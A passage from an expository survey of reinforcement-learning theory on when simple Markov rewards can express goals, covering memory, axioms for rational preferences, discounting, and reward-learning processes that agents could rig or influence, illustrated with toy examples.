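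They used the test to estimate how common the failures are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, which by default had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. They varied the numbers of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount rate, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Larger sets failed more often, as the counting above suggests, and so did sets whose policies were less alike. Many sets that failed the strict standard met the looser one. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people want, so these results don't show how often designers will have this problem.

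In a second experiment, a standard learning algorithm trained on a reward that the test had produced. The environment was a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, in which 35% of moves slipped sideways. The two acceptable policies were very cautious. Under both, an agent next to the fire steered at right angles to the direction it needed to go and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy with this reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. However, the designer had to know the acceptable policies beforehand to produce the reward.

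### Using several rewards at once

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted frequencies. A simple reward with a minimum return divides these points with a flat boundary, and the policies on one side pass. Miura shows that such a boundary can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies exactly when no weighted average of acceptable points equals a weighted average of unacceptable points. The lamp task fails this condition because the point halfway between the two acceptable policies is also halfway between the two unacceptable ones.

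The condition is weaker when the designer can use several simple rewards, each with its own minimum. A solution then exists exactly when no unacceptable policy is a weighted average of acceptable ones. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies, since each reward can exclude one.

Two rewards are enough for the lamp task. In Miura's solution, each use of the second action, b, gives 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the minimum returns are 2 and −8. The discounted count of b must therefore be between 2 and 8. Both acceptable policies meet this condition, with counts of 4.74 and 5.26, while the other two fail it, with counts of 0 and 10.

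Miura proves that this approach works for any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. A deterministic policy's point is always a corner of the region of possible points, so it can't be an average of other points.

The result doesn't extend to random policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has a discounted count of 5, so it passes both minimums even though it often repeats itself. Its point is halfway between those of the two acceptable policies, so no number of additional rewards could exclude it. Miura's rewards also work differently from ordinary ones because the agent only has to reach the minimums. It needs an algorithm that can satisfy constraints, and the rewards don't favor one acceptable policy over another.

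### Why memory doesn't help under a simple reward

If there is only one state, tossing a coin at every step earns the same under any simple reward as tossing it once and sticking with the result.

Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, proves a general version of this result. For every history-dependent policy and starting state, there is a policy without memory that has the same probability of being in each state and taking each action at every step. Suppose an agent is in a corridor at step 5 in 40% of runs. In 10% of runs it came from the kitchen and turns left, and in 30% it came from the office and turns right. An agent without memory can match these frequencies by turning left with probability 0.25 whenever it is in the corridor at step 5. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the two agents have the same chance of being in each state at step 6. Repeating the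 construction at every step matches the two policies throughout the run.

The expected return under a simple reward depends only on these probabilities, so it is the same for both policies. The policy without memory may have to act differently at different times, and Mansour notes in *The Return Function* that it must also be allowed to randomise.

With a discount rate, the matching policy doesn't need to depend on the time either, as long as it only has to match the discounted frequencies. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, note that textbooks have long included results of this kind for environments whose states and actions can be numbered, and extend the study to the continuous case. In the environment with one state, the policy a, b, a, b, … matches one that plays a with probability 0.526 at every step, so every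 simple reward gives the two policies the same expected return. But the "alternate" reward gives the first an expected return of 9 and the second about 4.49.

In *Pure Stationary Optimal Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, Gimbert describes several ways of scoring a run, including the discounted return, under which some deterministic stationary policy, which uses neither randomness nor memory, is always optimal. So if every optimal policy for a context-dependent reward requires memory, no simple reward on the same state can replace that reward.

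The converse fails for order equivalence because some objectives need no memory and still have no order-equivalent simple reward. In one of Gimbert's examples, a run's score is the highest reward that the agent receives infinitely often. If action a gives 1 and action b gives 0, always choosing a and tossing a coin between a and b at every step both score 1, while always choosing b scores 0. A simple reward can make the first two policies equal only by giving a and b the same reward, but then all three policies are tied.

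Pestien and Wang (1993), in *Finite-stage reward functions having the Markov adequacy property*, completely characterise the rewards that still have this kind of match for runs of a fixed length. Their reward is a bounded function of the whole sequence of states. It has the Markov adequacy property if, for every strategy, some randomised strategy that depends only on the current state gives the same expected reward. If there are at least three states and the reward doesn't depend on their order, it has the property exactly when it meets what they call the linear sections property, which they describe as easy to check.

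Pestien and Wang (1998), in *Markov-achievable payoffs for finite-horizon decision models*, also let the reward depend on actions, and they require only that the plan without memory do at least as well as the original plan. They again find a necessary and sufficient condition. The requirement fails if the first state is random, the second is always the same, and the reward is 1 when the third matches the first, because an agent with memory can always match the first state, while one without memory has to guess.

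The requirement can hold for rewards that aren't sums. Suppose the total reward is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step. The earlier probabilities multiply the value of every continuation by the same number, so they don't change which continuation is best, and the agent needs no memory even though the reward isn't simple.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate apply the stricter standard of order equivalence to three classes of task. In the first, the agent has several simple rewards and a rule for combining their expected returns. They prove that if any single simple reward ranks all policies the same way as the rule, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining the preferences of individuals into those of a group.

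Suppose a robot serves two wards. Action a gives the first ward a reward of 1, and action b gives the second ward the same. The designer wants to maximize the lower of the two expected returns. At γ = 0.9, "always a" and "always b" both score 0, while a coin toss at every step scores 5. Under any simple reward, the coin toss earns the average of the other two policies' returns, so it can't beat both. A single reward would work only if one ward's return were never higher than the other's, because the designer could then maximize that return and ignore the other ward.

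Skalse and Abate suggest that such an objective may require memory, since the best choice can depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. In this example, the agent needs to randomize but doesn't need memory. The score depends on expected returns, and for any policy with memory, there is a policy without memory that has the same expected returns. Memory would help if the designer cared about the lower of the two actual returns in each run, because an agent that remembered neglecting one ward could make up for it.

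The second class is tasks that call for caution. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. One way to model this is to maximise the average square root of the return, which is 2.24 for the certain option and 1.66 for the gamble. The value of an extra unit of reward then depends on how much the agent already has. The first unit adds 1 to the square root, while the second adds only 0.41.

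Skalse and Abate prove that no simple reward can produce such a square root when γ is at least 0.5. If two simple rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. Its conclusion need not hold within an environment that branches like a tree, where each final state reveals the entire history. A designer who knows such an environment can assign any total to each final state. Skalse and Abate object that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

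*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller case in which an agent needs memory to be cautious. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total minus four times the variance. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, the total is always 1 and the score is 1. If the state doesn't show the first reward, an agent without memory does best by always choosing 1, which gives an average of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.5. No simple reward on that state can replace this score, but Bowling and colleagues note that adding the missing information to the state solves the problem.

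Skalse and Abate call their third class modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their main example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep the option of returning but not to use it. In any one environment, a simple reward can produce the same ranking as a modal one, because the designer can work out where the agent would get stuck and penalise it for going there. But no single simple reward works in all environments, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the ranking. For example, a penalty for entering a room is right if the door locks behind the agent, but if the door opens from both sides, the same penalty keeps the agent out of a harmless room.

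The multi-objective result is the strongest of the three because it holds even when the designer knows the environment exactly. The other two matter most when the environment is unknown or may change, such as when a robot trains in a simulator and then works in a real building. Skalse and Abate note that algorithms already exist for some tasks in each class, so a task without a simple reward may still be learnable.

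### The objection about states the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues give another example with two states, left and right. The agent starts on the left, and the only acceptable policy takes action b on the left and action a on the right. But taking b on the left keeps the agent there forever, so a policy that takes b in both states produces the same runs, and no simple reward can rank it lower.

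Bowling and colleagues reply that this isn't a failure of reward. They treat a goal as a preference about what happens, so two policies that produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities must be equally good. A designer who still prefers one of them, they argue, is expressing a preference about impossible outcomes.

The reply is convincing when the environment is known exactly. If the designer cares what the agent would do on the right, it is presumably because the agent might end up there. The designer can add this possibility to the environment, for example as a 1% chance of starting on the right. A penalty for playing b there then separates the two policies.

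Whether the "always go in the same direction" example withstands the objection depends on where the agent can start and whether it can slip. Suppose it always starts in the centre of the grid and never slips. A simple reward can allow all four directions in the centre, only left in the cells to the left of it, only right in the cells to the right, and likewise for up and down. Every optimal run then goes in a single direction. Other policies tie with the original four, but they differ only in cells they never reach or in how they choose the first direction. If the agent can start in or slip into any cell, the example withstands the objection, because the reward must then allow all four directions in every cell. The example of circling an obstacle in either direction also withstands it, because both routes pass through the same cells and the reward must allow both directions in each.

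"Repeat", "alternate", rock-paper-scissors and the robot serving two wards are unaffected because their environments have only one state. The lamp task is also unaffected, because the agent sees both colours whatever it does.

Modal tasks are harder to reconcile with the reply. Suppose a robot stays in a room and never tries the door. What happens is the same whether or not the door is locked, but the robot can return only if it is unlocked. If goals can concern only what happens, the designer can't prefer one case to the other, even though wanting the robot to remain able to return seems reasonable.

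Bowling and colleagues accept that the lamp task doesn't depend on unreachable states, but they reject it because it violates one of the axioms they propose for rational preferences.

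## The view that rational preferences decide which rewards are simple

Bowling and colleagues start from what someone wants to happen, before fixing any environment or set of policies. They ask which preferences an agent can satisfy by maximising a sum of simple rewards, and conclude that the reward hypothesis holds if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of these axioms are standard in decision theory and on their own allow a reward to depend on the entire history, so the fifth is needed to make the reward simple.

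### The four standard axioms

The preferences compare lotteries, which give a probability to each finite history. Each step of a history consists of an observation and an action. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed the standard axioms in the 1940s:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
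- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give every history a number, its utility, so that the preferred one of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and scale of these numbers are arbitrary.

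This already gives the agent a reward. The designer can reward each step by the amount it raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. But as Bowling and colleagues point out, computing this reward may require remembering the entire past. "Alternate" satisfies all four axioms, with its return as the utility.

### Temporal γ-indifference

The fifth axiom limits how a step can change the value of what follows it. Let t be a step and let t·A be the lottery A with t added at the start of every history. The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires each step t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the person is indifferent between these two lotteries:

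- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) = 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. Each gives the person an even chance of A or B and an even chance of going through t first. The only difference is whether t comes before A or before B, and the axiom requires the person to be indifferent between the two lotteries.

In terms of utility u, the axiom means that

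u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So a step can shrink the differences between possible futures only if it shrinks them all by the same factor, and it can't reverse any of them.

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a utility function of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is any history and the reward r(t) depends only on the step t.

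The proof sets the utility of the empty history to 0 and lets r(t) be the utility of t on its own. When A is the history h and B is the empty history, the axiom gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the required form. Conversely, subtracting the formula for one future from the formula for another cancels r(t) and leaves the axiom.

The theorem also implies that a few comparisons determine a reward. If one delivery has a utility of 10 and two in a row have a utility of 19, the reward is 10 and the discount is 0.9, because 19 = 10 + 0.9 × 10. These two numbers determine the utility of a hundred deliveries. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers rewards and discounts this way from histories of at most two steps.

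The axiom is necessary only if the reward must rank every lottery correctly, including lotteries over histories that cannot occur in a particular environment. "Repeat" breaks the axiom because playing a is better than playing b after an a but worse after a b. It still has a substitute, the simple reward for playing a. Breaking the axiom rules out a simple reward that is order equivalent in all environments, but a designer may still find a substitute for a particular environment.

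### What the discount can depend on

The discount γ(t) can depend only on the observation and action in step t. If it is a constant below 1, the result is the ordinary discounted return. A discount of 1 at every step gives a plain sum of rewards, which also covers average rewards, because a policy with a higher long-run average eventually has a higher total.

A discount of 0 at a step makes everything after that step irrelevant. In the fire alarm example, giving the alarm a discount of 0 correctly makes a later memo worthless, but it also makes leaving the building worthless. A discount of 0 therefore works only if nothing after the alarm matters.

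When discounts vary, the agent needs to know them as well as the rewards. Bowling and colleagues note that the designer can send them separately or multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it. The multiplied reward is no longer simple, since the reward for a step depends on the steps before it. The agent can still choose well without memory, because the earlier discounts multiply the returns of all its options by the same number. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, mention that letting the run end at random can also imitate a discount. A 20% chance of ending has the same effect on expected returns as a discount of 0.8.

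The axioms cover only finite histories, so comparing policies over endless runs needs a further assumption. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, the lottery it produces is always at least as good. This can leave policies unranked. Suppose that, without discounting, one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while another earns 0.5 once and then nothing. The first policy's total keeps switching between 1 and 0, so neither policy stays ahead. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call the assumption natural but only one of several choices.

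### Earlier axioms

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applies the axioms to prospects instead of histories. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything that follows. Pitis uses prospects because a finished history leaves out what could have happened. For example, someone might judge a drive home by how dangerous it was, even if nothing went wrong.

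Pitis adds three axioms to the standard four. The first requires the person to be indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour from a given state. The second requires the distant future to matter less and less. The third and most important, dynamic consistency, requires the person to rank plans for what follows an action the same way before and after taking it. Together the axioms give a reward and a discount for each state and action. The discount can exceed 1 if an action makes the whole future matter more, as long as the distant future still matters less and less.

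Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the history. If they do depend on it, one can merge equivalent histories into states, much as Haskell does.

One of Pitis's examples shows why a fixed discount isn't always enough. An agent walks along a cliff forever and can jump down from the high path to the middle one, and from there to the low one, but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the low path 100. The best plan from the high path is worth 70, or 60 if the agent first takes another step there. From the middle path, these values are 80 and 70.

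With a fixed discount of 0.9, the reward for a step on the high path has to be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, and on the middle path it has to be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Staying on the high path forever is then worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, but the high path should be worth more. Every other fixed discount also puts the high path 10 below the middle one. Discounts of 0.5 on the high path and 0.875 on the middle path give the correct values of 50 and 0.

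However, Pitis proves that for any preferences that satisfy the axioms and any fixed discount below 1, exactly one simple reward gives every action in every state its true value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. This reward has the same optimal stationary policies as the original preferences, so the two are optimal-set equivalent. The cliff example shows that they need not be order equivalent. Pitis considers this a potentially serious problem, for the same reason that Skalse and Abate prefer order equivalence.

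Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use lotteries over histories, as Bowling and colleagues later did, and need only one additional axiom, memorylessness. Under this axiom, if one future is better than another from some state, it is still better after any path to that state. They also study two stronger conditions. Additivity implies that the agent can optimise each part of a run separately. Under path-obliviousness, only the starting and final states matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics.

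The table shows the utility of a step t followed by a history h when each condition holds along with the four standard axioms.

| Condition | Utility of t followed by h |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), for some m(t) > 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Temporal γ-indifference with a constant γ | r(t) + γu(h) |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state) |

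In the last row, the whole reward has the form of potential shaping without discounting.

Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to additivity if every discount is 1, and to memorylessness if discounts can also exceed 1. The second result needs a small correction because a step with a discount of 0 makes all futures equally good, which the 2022 form of memorylessness forbids. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) restate memorylessness to allow such steps, which they call terminal events.

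### When the past changes the value of an outcome

Suppose a first dose of a painkiller is worth 5, a second dose straight afterwards is worth −10, and resting is worth 0. A dose is then 5 better than resting at first, but 10 worse straight after another dose. The axiom would hold only if γ(dose) were −2, a value it doesn't allow.

A preference can break the axiom even if no such reversal occurs. Suppose the second dose still helps, but is worth only 2 instead of 5. The dose then requires a discount of 0.4, but a meal is worth 1 both before and after the first dose, which requires a discount of 1. The axiom fails because no single discount fits both. The person ranks a dose above a meal and a meal above nothing, both before and after the first dose, but their ranking of gambles changes. A one-in-three chance of a dose is worth 1.67 at first, which is more than the meal, but only 0.67 after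 a dose, which is less.

The designer can fix this by adding the time since the last dose to each observation. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by applying the axioms to what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. A reward that is simple for the designer may then still be context-dependent for the agent, as with the fire alarm that the agent can't hear.

Finer descriptions also create impossible histories, such as a dose followed immediately by an observation of no recent dose. Taken literally, the axioms require preferences about these histories too. Bowling and colleagues suggest that one could define a weaker version of the fifth axiom for states that include the output of a finite-state device, but they don't develop the idea.

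### Combining objectives with different discount rates

A context-dependent reward can also arise from combining simple ones. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. The agent adds up the two returns.

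The table shows how much the next day's choice is worth from two points of view.

| When the agent judges tomorrow's action | Play | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Tomorrow | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Today the agent prefers to work tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes it prefers to play. Playing once and then working forever has a return of 3.20, compared with 3.00 for always working and 1.00 for always playing, so the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. If it recalculates from scratch each day, it puts off work every time and gets a return of only 1.00.

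As with the painkiller, no single discount factor fits. A day's delay reduces play to 50% of its value and work to 90%, but temporal γ-indifference requires the same factor for both.

Pitis proves that no general method can combine objectives with different discounts without memory. The proof assumes that each objective and their combination satisfy the four standard axioms and dynamic consistency, and that the combination is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every state. With two objectives, each value is multiplied by its own discount after one step, but the combined value has only one discount, so the weights can stay the same only if all three discounts are equal.

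Letting the weights depend on the past fixes this. In the example, the agent can use an overall discount of 0.9 and remember a weight for play, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 after each day. The reward for play is then 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, while the reward for work is always 0.3. The agent plays once and works from then on, for a return of 3.20.

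In general, the designer needs one extra number for each objective, which is far less than the full history. When the discounts depend on the agent's actions, these numbers do too. Here the discounts are fixed, so the weight depends only on how much time has passed. It takes a new value every day, so an exact ranking needs infinitely many states, but one bit that records whether the first day is over is enough for optimal behaviour.

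This repair lets the agent's initial preferences control its behavior permanently. Pitis argues that later generations shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes, and proposes letting past weights fade gradually. In one calculation, the agent's tastes shift over the first ten steps towards occasional play. If the original weights never fade, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the standards of the first step. If they fade slowly, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105 by the same standards. If the agent ignores past weights completely at each step, it plays for the first five steps, and the value drops to 2.635. Slow fading therefore loses little value by the first step's standards, but it gives up some dynamic consistency.

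### Whether people's goals satisfy the axioms

Many ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. Someone who values variety has preferences like "alternate". Someone who made a promise values keeping it, but might not value the same action without the promise. A nurse who wants to be fair over time cares more about a ward that has had less attention.

The usual reply is that these descriptions are too coarse. "Driving across town" and "driving across town as promised" are different outcomes, and the axiom can hold once the state includes the promise. This reply is convincing for promises and variety, which need only a short record, but fairness over time may need a count of past visits to each ward, and that count can grow without limit.

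The designer still has to choose the rewards carefully. If keeping a promise earns 5 and breaking it earns 0, the agent can gain reward by making promises that nobody wants. Rewards of 0 for keeping a promise and −5 for breaking it give the agent the same incentive to keep a promise it has made, without encouraging it to make more.

The reply, like the claim that added memory always works, is too easy to satisfy if descriptions can be arbitrarily detailed. It is informative only if the designer decides in advance what the state may include.

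Other goals conflict with the standard axioms, and a record of the past doesn't resolve the conflict. For example, the designer of the robot serving two wards considers serving only the first ward as bad as serving only the second. The independence axiom then requires a coin toss between them to be equally bad, but the designer prefers the coin toss. One could treat "served after a fair draw" as a separate outcome, but that would assign value to the draw itself, when the designer only wanted to share the returns between the wards.

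Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a minimum requirement violate independence too. Suppose a plan must have an average safety score of at least 0. Plan A earns a reward of 1 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 5 with a score of −2, so A is better because only A meets the requirement. Now suppose each plan is mixed with a third plan, which earns 0 and has a safety score of 4, by tossing a fair coin to decide which of the two to follow. Both mixtures meet the requirement, but the one with B earns 2.5 on average and the one with A only 0.5, so the preference reverses.

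Completeness is also a strong requirement. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that a designer who writes down a simple reward must treat all goals as comparable. Someone may have no settled preference between more justice and more mercy without being indifferent between them, but a simple reward still fixes an exchange rate between the two.

Recent work changes the axioms or the state to accommodate goals that don't fit. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses a state that includes a "stock", a running record of the rewards so far. This helps with a goal such as keeping the total between 8 and 10, since another unit of reward is useful at 7 but harmful at 10. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that living things pursue a different kind of goal,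 because an open-ended process of survival and replication has no fixed objective. This argument challenges how widely the reward hypothesis applies.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. Rational preferences can then include a bonus for unpredictability, so an agent with three equally good moves can strictly prefer to choose among them at random. No simple reward can produce this strict preference, as with rock, paper and scissors.

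Shakerinava and colleagues drop the continuity axiom in their 2025 paper to allow for an outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any added chance of it. Two numbers are then enough to represent the agent's preferences. The agent first maximises the probability of avoiding that outcome, and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In a known environment, a large penalty for the outcome can sometimes replace the first number. If any two plans that differ in risk differ by at least one percentage point, and their other rewards never differ by more than 10, a penalty above 1,000 always makes the agent prefer the safer plan. But if two plans differ in risk by only one in a million, the same penalty may be far too small.

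## The view that it depends on whether the agent can influence the condition

So far, someone has always known the right reward in advance, even when its value depended on the past. An agent may instead have to find out, while acting, which of several rewards applies. For example, the courier might set off without knowing whether speed or fuel matters more that day, and could phone the dispatcher to ask.

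Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward while pursuing it. One fixed reward on the history can always replace the uncertain one, whether the agent is discovering its goal or choosing it. On this view, then, the important question is whether the agent's actions can influence what it learns about its reward.

### Weighting the candidate rewards

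Suppose a run lasts a fixed number of steps. A complete history is the full record of its actions and observations. Each candidate reward assigns every complete history a number, which serves as its return. Given a complete history, a reward-learning process assigns a probability to each candidate. The process might work by asking questions or watching how people behave.

The agent tries to do well by the reward it will have learned when the run ends. If the run produces the complete history h, the agent's score is

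W(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R(h),

where the sum covers all candidates R. A policy's value is the average of W(h) over the runs it could produce. W is a single function of the complete history, with no doubt about which reward applies, and every policy has the same value under W as it had under the learning process. So W ranks all policies correctly.

Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and accepts the answer. The banker reward is easy to earn, so it is worth 10 in every history, while the doctor reward is worth 1. W is therefore 10 if the child hears "banker" and 1 if it hears "doctor".

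W is still a history-based reward, and the value of an early action can depend on what the agent does later. Armstrong (2018), in *Reward function learning*, imagines a robot that can cook or wash, and a lever, which the robot can push, that sets which of the two earns reward. Until the robot pushes it, each reward has probability one half. Suppose cooking is worth 1 under the cooking reward and 0 under the washing reward, and every move reduces the reward by 0.05 under both. If the robot cooks in one move and then stops, it scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.45. If it cooks and then spends three more moves setting the lever to "cook", it scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The extra moves earn no reward themselves, but they raise the expected value of the cooking it has already done from 0.5 to 1.

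Different learning processes can also produce the same W. For example, a second process could have W as its only candidate, with probability 1 whatever happens. This process never learns anything, so no agent can manipulate it, but its weighted reward is still W. Because W is not enough to determine whether an agent can steer the learning process, Armstrong and colleagues examine the process directly.

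### When probabilities act as weights

If the agent will learn nothing more about its reward, the probabilities it assigns to the candidate rewards are constant. Maximising the expected value of the uncertain reward is then the same as maximising the average of the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. If the candidates are simple rewards, their average is simple too.

Suppose the motorway is worth 10 if speed matters and 2 if fuel matters, while the back road is worth 4 if speed matters and 7 if fuel matters. A courier who can't reach the dispatcher, and considers both goals equally likely, should value the motorway at 6 and the back road at 5.5. A single reward that gives half its weight to speed and half to fuel assigns the routes the same values. The courier behaves the same way whether "one half" is the probability that speed is the goal or the importance of speed within a mixed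 goal.

Two probability distributions over rewards are interchangeable for the same reason if they have the same weighted average. Call the two rewards S and F. An even chance of 1.5S − 0.5F or 1.5F − 0.5S averages to 0.5S + 0.5F, so it leads to the same behaviour as an even chance of S or F. The weights on S and F can be negative because they aren't probabilities. A negative weight means that the agent does better when that reward is low.

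This stops working once the courier can phone the dispatcher. The courier can then take the motorway if speed matters and the back road if fuel matters, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5. The call would add nothing under the half-and-half reward. The courier's state has to include the dispatcher's answer, much as a reward machine records an instruction. But if the courier also chooses whom to ask, or whether to ask, it may be able to choose the answer.

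### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule out different kinds of influence. Both depend on the agent's prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in.

After each complete history, the weighted average of the candidate rewards is a mixed reward, such as half banker and half doctor. We can average these mixtures again over all the runs a policy could produce. A process is unriggable if this overall average is the same for every policy, starting from any point in a run, and riggable otherwise. In an unriggable process, the agent may not know which reward it will learn, but it can't shift the average.

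An uninfluenceable process meets a stronger condition. There must be a rule that gives each reward a probability based on the environment alone, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history).

An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, expresses the same idea informally: the outcome depends only on an outside fact that the agent can't control.

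Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent's expected future probability for an environment equals its current probability, however it plans to gather evidence. If the agent expected that probability to rise, it should already assign a higher one. Under an uninfluenceable process, the probabilities of the rewards depend only on those of the environments, so the agent can't change the expected future probabilities of the rewards either.

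The career example has four environments, one for each combination of answers the parents would give. The child always uses the same learning rule, but its prior determines which properties the process has.

| Child's prior | Value of asking the mother | Value of asking the father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would say "banker" (1/2) or both "doctor" (1/2) | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations equally likely (1/4 each) | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
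| Mother would say "banker" and father "doctor" (certain) | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

With the first prior, the parents agree, and the child only has to find out what they agree on. With the third, the child picks its career by choosing whom to ask. The child could still begin with equal probabilities and update them when it hears an answer, which looks like ordinary learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the 2020 paper, warns that starting with a prior and updating it on evidence isn't enough to prevent manipulation.

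With the second prior, asking either parent leads to the banker reward half the time and the doctor reward half the time, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it could be in this environment or in the one where both would say "banker". The child is now certain of the banker reward, so an uninfluenceable rule would have to give that reward probability 1 in both environments. But if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the rule would likewise have to give the doctor reward probability 1 in the environment where the parents disagree. No rule can give both rewards probability 1 in the same environment.

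More generally, the child's process is unriggable exactly when the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, because the two parents are then equally likely to say "banker". It is uninfluenceable only when the parents can't disagree.

### A reward the agent can use at every step

In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong proves a stronger result about the replacement reward for an unriggable process. Here each candidate gives a reward at every step, and the process assigns each candidate a probability after every partial history. If the agent receives, at each step, the average of the candidates' rewards weighted by their current probabilities, then maximising the total of these rewards is the same as maximising the reward that the agent will eventually learn.

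The proof considers one candidate R and one step, at which R gives a reward r. In the agent's final score, r counts in proportion to the probability that R has at the end of the run. There are two cases:

- If the step is still to come, consider the moment when the agent reaches it. Because the process is unriggable, R's expected final probability equals its probability at that moment. Weighting r by the current probability therefore gives the same expected value as weighting it by the final one.
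- If the step is in the past, r is already fixed, and R's expected final probability is the same for every policy. Its contribution is a constant that no future action can change.

The two scores, summed over all steps and candidates, differ only by a constant, so they rank every plan in the same order.

In a version of the robot example, the robot asks an owner instead of using the lever, and the owner is equally likely to answer "cook" or "wash". If the robot cooks before asking, it receives 0.5 for the pizzas, which is the average of the two values they could turn out to have, 1 and 0. With the lever, the robot can make the final value 1 every time, so 0.5 is the wrong reward.

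If the candidates are simple rewards, the new reward depends only on the state, the action and the current probabilities. Adding those probabilities to the state makes the reward simple, as the first view predicts. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning, which update their estimate of an action's value one step at a time, then work without changes. Armstrong points out that under a riggable process, an agent can't judge the value of any action until the run is over.

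### The equivalent uninfluenceable process

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly on a larger set of environments. The two processes give the same probability to every observation and the same expected mixture of rewards after every complete history. They therefore have the same W, so each policy has the same value under both, and the same policies are optimal. The larger set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, each of which fixes what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions.

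The child's second prior illustrates the construction. Let B be the banker reward and D the doctor reward. Before the child asks anyone, the expected mixture is 0.5B + 0.5D. If either parent says "banker", the mixture becomes B, a shift of 0.5B − 0.5D. If either says "doctor", it becomes D, a shift of 0.5D − 0.5B. The construction assigns each environment a reward equal to the starting mixture plus the shifts from both parents' answers, including the answer the child never hears.

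| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Reward in this environment | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1.5B − 0.5D | 14.5 |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5B + 0.5D | 5.5 |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5B + 0.5D | 5.5 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5D − 0.5B | −3.5 |

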